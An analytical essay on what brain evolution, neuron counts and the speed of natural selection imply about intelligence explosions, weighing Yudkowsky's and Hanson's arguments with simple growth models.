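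If ravens are as intelligent as apes, they match them with about a quarter of the neurons, which would be good evidence that organisation matters. But two species can pass the same tests without being equally intelligent. A test may be too easy to reveal an ape's advantage, or may suit something the bird already does in the wild, such as hiding food. The comparison shows that particular feats don't require as many neurons as an ape has, but it doesn't show whether general intelligence does.

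Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor about 300 million years ago, and their brains are also organised differently. The bird pallium has clusters of neurons where the mammalian cortex has layers. *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* concludes from such cases that complex cognition doesn't require the architecture of a mammalian brain. However, *NSF Workshop Report* describes evidence that, at a finer scale, parts of the bird pallium also have layers and columns, which suggests that they process information in a similar way to the cortex.

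It isn't clear which arrangement computes more per neuron. *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* suggests that birds might need more neurons than mammals for the same computation, because they lack the pyramidal neurons that form long connections in the mammalian cortex. The paper also proposes that clusters might be better than layers for encoding tool use. These suggestions favor opposite arrangements, and we can't tell which is right by counting neurons.

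### Differences between people

People all have the same kind of brain, so comparing them avoids the problem of testing different species. Researchers can now measure brain size with scans, whereas in the nineteenth century they had to estimate it from the outside of the head. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined results from 194 independent samples with more than 26,000 participants. In healthy people, the correlation between brain volume and IQ was 0.24.

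A correlation of 0.24 means that brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in IQ scores. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points, so a person whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average would be expected to score 3.6 points above average. Among people with the same brain volume, scores would still have a standard deviation of about 14.6 points. Brain volume is therefore a very weak predictor of a person's IQ score.

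The exact correlation depends on which studies are included and how they are combined. Pietschnig and colleagues tried 432 reasonable ways to do the analysis and got correlations from 0.10 to 0.37. The correlation was 0.31 for tests that better measure general ability. But published results were higher than unpublished ones and estimates have fallen over time, so they think the overall figure is probably too high. An early brain-scan study reported a correlation of 0.51 in men, but it tested only 20 of them.

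*Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports a correlation of 0.276 between brain size and intelligence among 18,426 people in UK Biobank, a single large sample that avoids some of the difficulties of combining small studies. It also notes that men and women differ substantially in average brain size but very little, if at all, in average intelligence, so other features of the brain must make up for the difference in size.

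Hardware may also account for some of the remaining 94% of the variation, because brain volume is only a rough measure of it. Two brains of the same size can contain very different numbers of neurons. *The uniqueness of the human brain* describes three studies of the human cortex in which individual neuron counts ranged from 10 to 25 billion, from 14.7 to 32 billion and from 7.2 to 14.4 billion, though some of that spread may come from measurement error.

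Brains also differ in the thickness of the cortex and the condition of the white matter. Both affect how well the brain works, and neither is clearly hardware or software. Measurement error in the test contributes to the unexplained variation too. Even the 6% that volume accounts for may not be an effect of volume. Yudkowsky points out that poor nutrition or parasites in childhood could both reduce brain size and lower test scores.

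Learning is a clearer example of software affecting intelligence. *The Emergence of Intelligence* retells the neurologist Oliver Sacks's account of Joseph, an 11-year-old deaf boy who had never been exposed to fluent sign language. Joseph could see, distinguish and use things, but according to Sacks he seemed unable to plan or hold abstract ideas in mind. Giving a child a language requires no extra neurons. But growing up without one may also change how the brain develops, so Joseph probably differed from other children in more than what he knew.

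Exceptional people put a limit on how much extra brain hardware great ability requires, because large differences in achievement can arise between brains of roughly normal size. The mathematician John von Neumann did far more than twice the scientific work of an average person but, as Yudkowsky notes, didn't seem to need a brain twice the average size. Some people have brains 25% larger than average and are not superintelligent, so small differences in volume have no dramatic effect by themselves.

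### Yudkowsky's argument from brain growth

Fossil skulls record how brain size changed as human ancestors became more intelligent. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky uses this record to argue that better brain algorithms made extra neurons more valuable. He starts from the fact that energy spent on the brain is not available for anything else. If a little more energy would produce more surviving offspring when spent on the immune system than on the brain, selection will favour animals that shift energy to the immune system. In a stable species, the last unit of energy should therefore give the same benefit wherever it is spent.

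Suppose a mutation improves the human brain's algorithms, so that it can do the same work on 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. The effect on brain size depends on whether further thinking is worth the energy it uses. If an animal is already clever enough to outwit the deer it hunts, being cleverer may bring no more meat. Selection should then favour a smaller brain that does the same work with less energy.

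The brains of human ancestors grew. Yudkowsky compares this to the Jevons paradox in economics, in which more efficient lighting can lead people to spend more on lighting because each unit of electricity produces more light. By the same reasoning, better algorithms made each neuron more useful, so evolution favored having more of them. He concludes that greater intelligence substantially increased fitness, and that larger brains substantially increased intelligence.

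A simple model shows how strong this conclusion can be. Suppose better organisation makes *N* neurons do the work of *aN*, and each real neuron has a fitness cost of *c*. Suppose also that the benefit of one more neuron's worth of work is *k* / (*aN*)^*s*. The exponent *s* measures how quickly returns diminish: at *s* = 1, doubling the amount of work halves the value of the next unit. Since each real neuron does *a* units of work, its benefit equals its cost when

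*N* = (*k* / *c*)^(1/*s*) × *a*^(1/*s* − 1).

When efficiency *a* rises, the brain grows if *s* is less than 1 and shrinks if *s* is greater than 1. Its size stays the same if *s* is exactly 1, which means that fitness rises with the logarithm of the work done. So if better organisation was the only thing that changed, the growth of the human brain rules out logarithmic or worse returns, but not all diminishing returns. With *s* = 1/2, four times as much work brings only twice the benefit, and the brain still grows in proportion to its efficiency.

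Yudkowsky also takes how little brains grew as evidence against the view that steady gains in intelligence always require exponentially more hardware. He puts the human brain at around four times the size of a chimpanzee's, which is somewhat high. A chimpanzee's brain measures roughly 400 cubic centimetres and a human's about 1,300, a ratio of a little over three. The human brain is between 2.4 and 3.3 times the size of australopithecine brains. These lower ratios help his case, since he wants to show that human intelligence did not require a hundred times as much hardware.

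That inference is hard to test because nobody has a scale for measuring the gain in intelligence. If every doubling of hardware adds one unit, tripling the brain would add about 1.6 units, but whether that is enough to turn an ape into a human depends on how much intelligence a unit represents. In human evolution, a brain about three times as large was enough once its organisation had also improved. We cannot tell from the evolutionary record what tripling the brain would have done without those improvements, and Yudkowsky accepts that the record provides very little evidence about this.

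He believes that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is algorithmic. He argues that selection can change organ size quickly, so if enlarging an australopithecine brain had been enough to produce a human, evolution would probably have done it much sooner. He also expects better hardware and better algorithms to make each other more valuable. An innovation that costs a million dollars and improves everything a company does by 1% is a bad investment for a company worth ten million and an excellent one for a company worth a billion. Similarly, a better algorithm is worth more in a larger brain, and it might be worth too little to evolve in a brain the size of a spider's.

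### The scaled-up primate brain

Neuron counts suggest that hardware played a larger role. Humans may be more intelligent mainly because they have more neurons. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human brain follows the same scaling rules as other primate brains. It has the mass expected for its number of neurons, and the expected proportions of neurons in the cortex, the cerebellum and the rest of the brain. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* summarises these findings by calling the human brain a linearly scaled-up primate brain, with about three times as many neurons as a gorilla's or an orangutan's.

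According to the scaling papers, brains may also have grown because human ancestors found a way around the energy limits that hold back other apes. In the model, this lowers *c*. With *s* = 1/2, halving *c* makes the brain four times as large without any improvement in organisation, so brain growth alone cannot show that algorithms improved. The energy explanation also weakens Yudkowsky's argument about speed, because however useful extra neurons would be, a brain cannot grow quickly until its owner can feed them.

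But a human brain could have the normal number of neurons for a primate brain of its size and still be organised differently. Counting the cells requires breaking up the tissue, which destroys the connections between them. Similarly, two computers with the same number of transistors can run programs of very different quality, and a parts list would not reveal the difference. The scaling results are good evidence that human brains have no unusual surplus of neurons for their size, but weak evidence that apes' neurons would do the same work if there were more of them.

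The argument from brain growth also depends on how better organisation helps. In Yudkowsky's example, it lets a brain do the same work with fewer neurons. It might instead multiply what the whole brain achieves. Suppose ability equals *a* × log *N*, where *N* is the number of neurons, so that equal gains from hardware alone require exponentially more neurons. If fitness rises in proportion to ability and each neuron reduces fitness by *c*, fitness is highest when the brain has *a* / *c* neurons. Better organisation that doubled *a* would then double the size of the brain, even though extra neurons add very little ability. Brain growth is therefore compatible with the steep hardware requirements that Yudkowsky wants to rule out.

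Gains in intelligence can also be out of proportion to gains in fitness. Chimpanzees in Uganda often reach a grove of fruit trees to find that monkeys with brains half the size have already stripped much of the fruit. The chimpanzees can turn to termites or other food, but *The Emergence of Intelligence* reports that competition from the monkeys severely limits the number of chimpanzees. A large gain in intelligence may therefore bring no gain in fitness, though being slightly cleverer than one's rivals can sometimes bring many more offspring. Yudkowsky acknowledges this mismatch and gives the example of von Neumann, who had only one child.

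He also allows that the returns, which he infers were good while brains were growing, may have fallen recently. He infers from the size of Neanderthal brains that selection has not strongly favoured larger brains in recent evolutionary history. He thinks it plausible that algorithms kept improving while brains stopped growing or even shrank, which would mean that the benefits of further thinking, or of more neurons, had levelled off.

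Yudkowsky himself says that the most impressive gains in intelligence all come from a single species. Elephants and whales also evolved very large brains, and if growth shows that the benefits of a larger brain outweighed its drawbacks, it shows this for them too. But most of an elephant's neurons may serve its trunk and hearing. Brain growth is therefore evidence that extra neurons were useful, but not necessarily for general intelligence.

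## Why a brain cannot redesign itself

The main alternative to step 3 of the hardware argument is that evolution lacked the feedback an intelligence explosion needs. Better brains never replaced natural selection as the means of improving brains, so there would have been no explosion even if neurons had been fast and tiny and had used little energy.

### Yudkowsky's version

Yudkowsky set out this explanation in late 2008, in a blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts.

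Yudkowsky divides the work behind any solved problem into levels. When an engineer designs a bridge, the bridge is the lowest level. The second level is knowledge, such as how gravity works, and the third is knowledge about how to find things out, such as the scientific method. The fourth is the engineer's neural circuitry, and the highest is natural selection, which built that circuitry. People have made enormous progress on the lower levels, but building a better bridge or improving the scientific method doesn't change how natural selection works.

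An AI could connect the lowest level to the highest. Suppose someone asks it to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming problem, but if the AI's own memory uses the old algorithm, it can install the new one in itself and start its next task with a better memory.

Yudkowsky compares the two situations to two ways of owning a bond. If the bond pays $10 a year and the owner spends the interest, she has received $30 after three years. If she buys more bonds with the interest, her income compounds. Natural selection resembles the first case, because it could not use the better brains it produced to improve its search for brains.

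He also thinks that brains improved at a steady or slightly rising rate, since it did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. A hardware ceiling should have slowed improvement as brains approached it, whereas a lack of feedback would not have. But nobody can measure how much brains improved between these species, and the recent stability of human brain size looks more like the effect of a ceiling, unless brains went on becoming better organised without growing.

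If past progress happened without feedback, its rate is a poor guide to progress with feedback. *Surprised by Brains*, one of Yudkowsky's posts from the debate, illustrates this with an imaginary conversation about the first humans. A sceptic who has only seen natural selection at work supposes that brains might design things 50% faster, and concludes that they would need another eight billion years to take the lead.

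### A small growth model

A simple equation shows how much difference feedback can make. Let *A* be the ability of the brains or machines that are improving, and let *E* be the skill and effort of whatever improves them. Then

d*A*/d*t* = *E* × *A*^*p*.

The left side is the rate at which ability grows. The exponent *p* describes how the difficulty of finding improvements changes as ability rises. If *p* is 0, the next improvement is as easy to find as the last. If *p* is positive, improvements get easier to find, as when one adaptation makes several others possible. If *p* is negative, they get harder to find.

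With an outside improver such as natural selection, *E* is roughly constant. If *p* is also 0, ability grows linearly. If a system improves itself, *E* depends on *A*. When *E* is proportional to *A*, growth is exponential. When *E* rises faster than *A*, growth can be faster than exponential. For example, if *E* is proportional to the square of *A*, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and ability reaches infinity in a finite time. No real ability can be infinite, so some limit that the equation leaves out must slow growth before then.

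In the table, ability starts at 1 and initially grows by 0.1 per unit of time in every column.

| Time | *E* = 0.1, *p* = 0 | *E* = 0.1 × *A*, *p* = 0 | *E* = 0.1 × *A*², *p* = 0 | *E* = 0.1 × *A*, *p* = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 2.46 | 10 | 1.67 |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100 | 1.73 |
| 20 | 3 | 7.39 | infinite at time 10 | 2.24 |

At time 5, the system heading for infinity is only a third ahead of the one with no feedback. The system in the right-hand column has feedback but grows more slowly than the one without any, because improvements get harder to find faster than the system gets better at finding them.

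More generally, if *E* is proportional to *A*^*q*, ability explodes if *p* + *q* is above 1, grows exponentially if it is exactly 1, and grows more slowly than that if it is below 1. The evolution of brains gives some evidence about *p*, since steady progress under a constant improver suggests a value near 0. It gives almost none about *q*, because no animal redesigned its own brain. Even *p* might be different for an engineer, who searches differently from evolution.

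Yudkowsky expects a system that improves itself to "either flatline or blow up", because anything in between would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns. This model allows more intermediate outcomes than he suggests. If *p* and *q* add up to 1/2, ability reaches 4 at time 20 and 36 at time 100, compared with 11 at time 100 for linear growth, and it never explodes. However, Yudkowsky has in mind a chain of several equations and doubts that solving them would describe a real AI. The model also leaves out computing hardware, which could slow progress however clever the system becomes.

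### What blocks the loop in animals

Animals have no access to their own wiring. A person knows what she is looking at, but not how her visual cortex produces the image, and she cannot sense the state of her synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. Learning changes her synapses, but by rules she did not choose and cannot edit. Ten years of piano practice will make her a better pianist without giving her control over those rules.

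Animals also cannot pass on what they learn through their genes. When a monkey learns to crack nuts, its babies are not born knowing how. Quintin Pope's rough estimate in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* is that a brain making two updates a second would make about 1.2 billion in 20 years, whereas selection changes the population's mix of genes only slightly in that time. Human culture preserves some of this learning outside the genes.

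Even if experience could rewrite genes, the human genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, estimates that a full list would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons with at least 1,000 synapses each, which makes 10^14 synapses, and identifying one neuron out of 10^11 takes about 37 bits, because 2^37 is roughly 10^11.

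The genome has about 3 billion letters. Each letter is one of four possibilities and so holds two bits, which means the genome holds about 6 billion bits, or less than a gigabyte. The list of connections is about 600,000 times too long to fit. Zador puts the gap at six orders of magnitude or more, slightly above what these figures give. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues estimate a gap of five to six orders of magnitude for the cortex alone.

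The human brain has too many neurons for the genome to list which ones connect. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and a table of their connections needs about 90,000 bits, which fits easily in a genome that can hold up to 200 million. The marbled lungfish has more than 40 times as much DNA as a human, but even a genome that large would be about 15,000 times too small to hold such a table for a human brain.

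The human genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain instead of a complete wiring diagram. Such rules can still produce elaborate behaviour. Zador describes deer mice that grew up with foster mothers of another species and still dug burrows like those of their biological parents. But the genes for those burrows had to evolve through selection, which can change the wiring only by changing the rules. A mouse that works out a better burrow cannot add the design to its genome.

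Shuvaev and colleagues simulated this kind of inheritance with two artificial neural networks. A small network with about 2,000 parameters represented the genome. It generated the starting connections of a larger network with about 600,000 parameters, which represented the brain and learned to recognise handwritten digits. Even so, the large network identified 94% of the digits correctly before any training of its own, compared with 10% when its starting connections were random and about 98% with full training.

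However, the simulation includes a step that animals lack. After the large network had learned, the program adjusted the small network to reproduce the learned connections, then used it to generate the next brain. The researchers chose this method for efficiency and do not claim it is a realistic model of evolution. In a second test, with colour photographs, the inherited connections raised the network's starting score but did not make it learn faster. Writing experience back into genes might therefore pass on skills without making the next generation better at improving itself.

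### Mortal computation

Nobody can copy a trained brain. In 2022 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, introduced the term "mortal computation" for systems whose knowledge is tied to a particular piece of hardware. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) explains that these systems have no clear separation between software and hardware, so their knowledge disappears when the hardware fails. *Mortal Computation* (2023) develops the idea into a formal framework for machines that imitate living things.

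A synapse's strength has a useful effect only in combination with the neurons around it, and no two brains have exactly the same neurons in the same places. Even if someone could list the strengths of all the synapses in a pianist's brain, the list would be useless for another brain. The pianist can teach someone else to play, but the student has to change his own synapses through years of practice.

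Engineers design digital computers so that different machines can follow the same instructions and get the same results. The knowledge in a trained network is a file of numbers, which any suitable computer can load. A thousand copies can use what one copy has learned, and the knowledge survives if a machine breaks. Zador notes that engineers who train a network for a new task often reuse all or much of an old network's wiring, while an animal inherits only what fits into its genome. Hinton is interested in mortal computers because they could save energy, since a machine that does not have to behave exactly like every other machine can make freer use of its own physical properties.

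Copies also make it safer for a system to modify itself. A developer can change one copy of an AI, test it and delete it if it performs worse. An animal that rewired its own brain and made a mistake would have no earlier version to restore. Finding a useful change to an AI may still be difficult, because a developer can read every number in a large network without knowing what most of them contribute.

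Brains are a poor test of how much software can improve when the hardware is fixed, because no animal has received a thoroughly redesigned learning algorithm while its neurons and wiring stayed the same.

### Partial loops in evolution

Brains have had some influence on their own evolution. One route is the Baldwin effect, which the psychologist James Mark Baldwin described in 1896. Suppose a group of birds learns to open a new kind of nut. Birds that need less practice get more food and leave more offspring, so selection favours genes that make the skill easier to learn. After many generations, chicks may need almost no practice.

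In 1987 Hinton and Steven Nowlan used a simulation to show how much learning can help selection. Their simulated animals had 20 switches and benefited only if all 20 were set correctly. Without learning, evolution had to find one combination in about a million, and getting 19 right was no better than getting none. Hinton and Nowlan then let the genes leave some switches open and gave each animal 1,000 random tries at setting them.

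An animal born with ten correct switches and ten open ones has 1,024 combinations to search, and 1,000 tries give it about a 62% chance of success. An animal born with one more correct switch has only 512 combinations to search and usually succeeds sooner. Selection can now favor partial progress, even though no animal passes on the settings it has learned.

Selection should then favour animals that need less learning, as long as they are just as capable once mature. In Zador's example, a species that performs at 98% of its adult level from birth outcompetes one that starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up, if everything else is equal. Shuvaev and colleagues built a simple survival model in which, within several dozen generations, individuals with high innate ability replaced those that had to learn everything.

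In the growth model, the Baldwin effect makes *E* depend partly on *A*, because better learners can make selection more effective. But the effect fades once a behaviour is largely innate. Learning can even slow selection, since an animal that makes up for poor genes through practice may leave as many offspring as one with better genes.

Mate choice gives brains a more direct influence over the next generation. If females prefer intelligent males, their judgement affects which genes spread, and their more intelligent daughters may judge better still. Yudkowsky mentions that sexual selection may have sped up brain evolution in human ancestors over the last few million years. But a female can choose only among existing males, so she cannot invent a better brain. She also judges a male by his behaviour, such as his humour or singing, which may be only loosely related to how well his brain works.

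Some products of evolution have changed how evolution works. Sexual reproduction can bring together useful mutations from two different animals in one descendant. Without it, the second mutation would have to arise in a descendant of the animal that had the first. Biologists call a lineage's capacity to produce useful inherited variation its evolvability. Yudkowsky suggests that brains may have become more evolvable as they got better at correcting errors, because mutations were then more likely to be useful instead of fatal.

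These changes raised *E*, but intelligence did not cause most of them. Sex, for example, is probably more than a billion years old, much older than any brain. A single increase in *E* also cannot produce an explosion in the linear case. If selection became ten times as effective and stayed that way, ability would grow ten times as fast, but still linearly.

Humans may now be able to use their intelligence to make later generations more intelligent. Some companies offer to rank IVF embryos by genetic predictions of intelligence, although these predictions are still weak. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. If similar methods could raise intelligence, the resulting children might grow up to improve the methods.

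This loop would be slow because children take about two decades to grow up. If each generation were 10% better at research than the last, and generations were 25 years apart, research ability would rise by 46% in a century. An AI that improved by 10% a month would make the same gain in four months. Even 10% per generation might be optimistic, because researchers know little about how most of the relevant genes affect the brain.

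### Whether closing the loop would cause an explosion

The missing loop explains why no explosion occurred, but closing it would not necessarily cause one. Fermi's nuclear pile had feedback even while its multiplication factor was below 1. In Yudkowsky's account, Fermi's team withdrew a neutron-absorbing rod six inches at a time, and the neutron count rose and then levelled off after each step. The count kept climbing only after the team pulled the rod out another 12 inches.

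Early self-improving programs also levelled off. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO could modify the rules of thumb it used to make discoveries, including some of its rules for modifying rules. It made several useful changes and then ran out of improvements. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, reports that attempts to build an AI that could improve itself indefinitely had failed for half a century, and that critics called the idea the "bootstrap fallacy". Yudkowsky argues that programs like EURISKO were far less capable than their programmers and had few improvements within reach. If he is right, their failure is only weak evidence about what a much more capable system could do.

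Returns on self-improvement might also be too small for an intelligence explosion, however capable the system. Yudkowsky considers the case in which *w* units of work on self-improvement yield only log *w* units of gain. Adding that gain to the original work yields log(*w* + log *w*) in the next round. With natural logarithms and a million units of work, the first round yields 13.81551 units and the second yields 13.81552, so reinvesting the gains adds almost nothing even though the loop is closed.

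Hanson objects that anyone can predict infinite growth by picking two things that speed each other up and ignoring diminishing returns and every other factor. In practice, he says, dozens of factors affect one another and usually produce exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate. A real explosion would need a feedback loop much stronger than everything that slows it down.

His example is the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better tools, which would help them build even better ones. In 1968 his team demonstrated the computer mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. But these inventions did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thinks that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and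 users. Yudkowsky puts more weight on how quickly the results of one round of work can improve the next, and thinks this explains why human brains transformed the world and Engelbart's team did not.

Researchers also disagree about how large a single improvement to a mind can be. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's description of a scenario he doubts, in which one AI and a small team start with very few resources and find a big innovation in the AI's software. Hanson compares minds to cities, which work well because many details fit together. He doubts that anyone will find a theory that makes one city, or one mind, suddenly far better than all the others.

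Yudkowsky replies that selection reached human intelligence without visible diminishing returns, and that human thinking still has many obvious flaws to correct. Hanson answers that noticing a car's bumper is too heavy does not teach anyone how to build a car. Yudkowsky also acknowledges that intelligent redesign might have diminishing returns even where blind evolution did not. He considers this unlikely, but it cannot be ruled out from the evolution of brains, because selection made all of those improvements.

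## How natural selection searches, and how slowly

The second alternative to step 3 of the hardware argument is that evolution searched slowly and was not optimizing for intelligence. Brains might be far from their physical limits because evolution has not found better designs, or because cleverer animals did not leave more offspring.

### How a mutation spreads

If a mutation gives its carriers 3% more offspring than other animals, biologists write its advantage as *s* = 0.03. The mutation begins in a single animal, which may die young or fail to pass it on, so even a helpful mutation usually disappears.

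The statistician Ronald Fisher analysed this problem in 1922. According to *Fisher’s historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio*, he followed the random number of copies that each carrier leaves while the mutation is still rare. In a population of constant size, a useless mutation leaves one copy of itself per generation on average, and a helpful one leaves 1 + *s*. If the number of copies follows a Poisson distribution, the standard pattern for counts of independent chance events, the probability *P* that the mutation survives satisfies

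1 − *P* = e^(−(1 + *s*)*P*).

The left side is the probability that the mutation dies out, and the right side is the probability that none of the first carrier's copies starts a lasting line of descent. When *s* is small, the mutation's chance of surviving is close to 2*s*, so a mutation with a 3% advantage has about a 6% chance.

Luck matters less once the mutation is common, as *Fixation probability of a beneficial mutation conferring decreased generation time* explains. In a population of *N* animals, a mutation with advantage *s* that survives takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to reach every member. Yudkowsky calculates in his 2007 essay *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* that a mutation with a 3% advantage takes 875 generations to spread through a population of 500,000, or roughly 22,000 years at 25 years per generation. Population size makes little difference, since spreading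 through a population of 100,000 still takes 768 generations. The size of the advantage matters much more. A mutation with a 1% advantage takes 2,763 generations to spread through a million people, or about 69,000 years.

The mutation also has to occur first. With one copying error per 100 million DNA letters per generation, a particular mutation arises about once every 100 generations in a population of a million. If each occurrence has a 6% chance of surviving, the average wait for a successful one is about 1,700 generations, longer than the 921 generations it then takes to spread.

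The 2*s* rule assumes a small advantage and a large population of constant size. *Haldane’s formula in Cannings models* generalizes the rule by dividing 2*s* by the variance in the number of offspring, which is about 1 in the standard model. If a few lucky parents produce most of the young and the variance is 4, the mutation's chance of survival falls from 6% to 1.5%.

Very small advantages hardly help at all in a small population. A comment on *seq rerun evolutions are stupid but work anyways*, a LessWrong repost of Yudkowsky's essay, gives the fuller formula

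*P* = (1 − e^(−2*s*)) / (1 − e^(−4*Ns*)).

In a population of 10,000, a mutation with an advantage of 0.001% has a 0.0061% chance of spreading to everyone, compared with 0.005% for a neutral mutation. Evolution may therefore lose slight improvements to a brain almost as often as it loses changes that do nothing.

### Mutations that depend on one another

Brains have many parts that must work together, which slows evolution further. Suppose gene variant A is useful alone, while variant B raises fitness by 5% but only in animals that also have A. When 1% of the population has A, B helps only one in a hundred of its carriers, so its average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of spreading through the population is 0.1%. Once every animal has A, that chance rises to 10%.

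B therefore usually can't spread until A has, and a variant that needs both can't spread until B has. Even if one animal has the whole combination, mating can break it up in the next generation. Mutations that don't depend on one another can spread at the same time, but a long chain of dependent mutations has to spread in order.

If each step takes 1,000 generations, a mechanism that needs 100 successive steps takes 100,000 generations, or 2.5 million years at 25 years per generation. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a programmer who designs a mechanism with 100 interdependent parts in an afternoon. She can write the first part before it is useful because she already plans to write the second.

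In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky uses this limit to explain why human brains look like enlarged chimpanzee brains. A few hundred thousand generations separate the two species, enough for only a few hundred successive steps of 1,000 generations each. Stronger selection could make each step faster, or change more independent genes at once, but B, which depends on A, could still spread only after A had.

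### Information gained per generation

Another way to measure the speed of evolution is to count the information that selection adds to a species. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely possibilities. If half a species has blue eyes and half has brown, and selection leaves only blue, the species has gained one bit.

In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, Kimura (1961) measured genetic information by how unlikely a set of genes would be to arise by chance. He showed that this information grows in proportion to the fitness a population loses while better genes replace worse ones. Selection works through deaths and missed births, and a species can withstand only a limited number of these. He estimated that animals had gained only about 100 million bits (12.5 megabytes) in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian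 period.

Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates a limit he first derived in 1995 on how fast a species can gain information. He counts only information that affects an animal's body or behaviour. If each pair of parents has *N* offspring, the species can gain at most about log₂(*N*/2) bits per generation in the long run. Four offspring per pair allow one bit, and 16 allow three. This total has to cover every trait, from the immune system to the brain.

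Two million years is about 80,000 human generations. If human ancestors gained one bit per generation, and every bit went toward the brain, they could have gained 80,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes. Worden concludes that the human brain contains very little new design information compared with what mammal brains already had.

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay calculated a much faster rate for species that reproduce sexually. In his model, as Worden describes it, a genome has *G* bits, each either good or bad, and an animal's fitness is its number of good bits. The population doubles each generation and the fitter half survives. Without sex, the population gains about one bit per generation. With sex, it can gain about √*G* bits per generation, or 10,000 for a genome of 100 million bits.

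The large gain comes from the variation among animals. Across random genomes of 100 million bits, the number of good bits has a standard deviation of 5,000, and the fitter half of the population averages about 4,000 more good bits than the whole population. Sex then shuffles the survivors' genes, so the next generation again varies widely and selection can repeat the gain.

Worden calls MacKay's assumption that fitness is a simple sum absurd. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell works only if every enzyme works, so he thinks fitness is more like a product, which is zero if any factor is zero. But MacKay's result can still hold if fitness is a product, because selection in his model depends only on rank. If each good bit multiplied fitness by 1.001, the animals with the most good bits would still rank highest. Worden's objection is stronger for genes that are useless or fatal in the wrong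 combination. He also points out that useful mutations are rare and have to arise before selection can spread them, whereas half the bits in MacKay's model are good from the start.

Yudkowsky once relied on the one-bit limit. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), he argued that removing each harmful mutation requires one death, and calculated that selection could maintain at most 25 megabytes of meaningful DNA in a mammal. His computer simulation did not support this figure. A later summary, *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, explains that one death can remove many harmful mutations at once, because animals that carry more of them are more likely to die. He withdrew the calculation but still thought evolution had some speed limit.

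Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) proved a more general limit in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They measure how much selection changes the probable outcome of evolution compared with chance alone. For a given amount of variation in fitness, their limit equals the early limits multiplied by the population size, but a species can approach it only if selection on each gene is weak. Strong selection on one gene is inefficient because much of its effect is on how the gene spreads rather than whether it spreads.

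For an effective population of 10,000 with modest variation in fitness, Hledík and his colleagues' limit is 600 bits per generation. At that rate, a species could specify 10% of a human-sized genome in a million generations. They doubt this happened, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains. But at the same rate, human ancestors could have gained 6 megabytes in two million years, rather than Worden's 10 kilobytes.

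The theory therefore doesn't show that evolution had to be as slow as Worden claims. The faster rates are most plausible for traits that many genes each affect slightly, and less plausible for new mechanisms whose parts depend on one another. Even MacKay's 10,000 bits per generation is only 1,250 bytes every 25 years, about as much text as a long paragraph.

### Why selection often does not favour intelligence

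Selection can change brains quickly when it favors intelligence or brain size. In 2013 Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues reported breeding guppies for larger or smaller brains. After two generations, the brains of the two groups differed by about 9% relative to body size. Females with larger brains did better on a test that required them to distinguish numbers of objects, but the large-brained fish had smaller guts and fewer offspring.

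The guppies already had the genetic variation needed for larger brains, so a shortage of mutations had not kept their brains small. The larger-brained guppies had fewer offspring, which could explain why larger brains had not spread, though greater intelligence might have been more useful in a river with predators than in a laboratory tank. The result gives step 3 some support because it shows that larger brains have a disadvantage, but it doesn't show that guppy brains had reached a physical limit.

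Intelligence may also require a longer childhood. If 3% of young animals die each year, five more years before adulthood reduce the number of survivors by about 14%. Each survivor then needs about 16% more offspring to make up for the loss. In a growing population, late breeding is a disadvantage even without extra deaths. A family line that doubles every 20 years grows 32-fold in a century, while one that doubles every 25 years grows only 16-fold.

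Natural selection might also fail to reach a better brain because the steps towards it would make the animal less fit. The vertebrate eye is an example. Its nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a gap that causes a blind spot. An octopus's nerve fibres run behind these cells, so it has no blind spot. Rearranging the vertebrate eye would take many coordinated changes, and an eye halfway through them would probably work badly.

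Biologists call such a design a local optimum. Every small change makes it worse, although a very different design would be better. Brains may have similar flaws, but nobody knows how many there are or how much correcting them would help.

### Returns on selection in human ancestors

Yudkowsky argues that brains did not become harder to improve as they got better. His evidence includes the time between fossil species, which he puts at about 3.2 million years from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*.

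Anthropologists chose where to put these names, and different fossils would give different intervals. Yudkowsky answers this objection by saying that brain sizes, tools, campfires and the throat shapes needed for speech seem to show steady or slightly accelerating progress. But he is judging by eye, and better tools may reflect knowledge people passed on rather than better brains.

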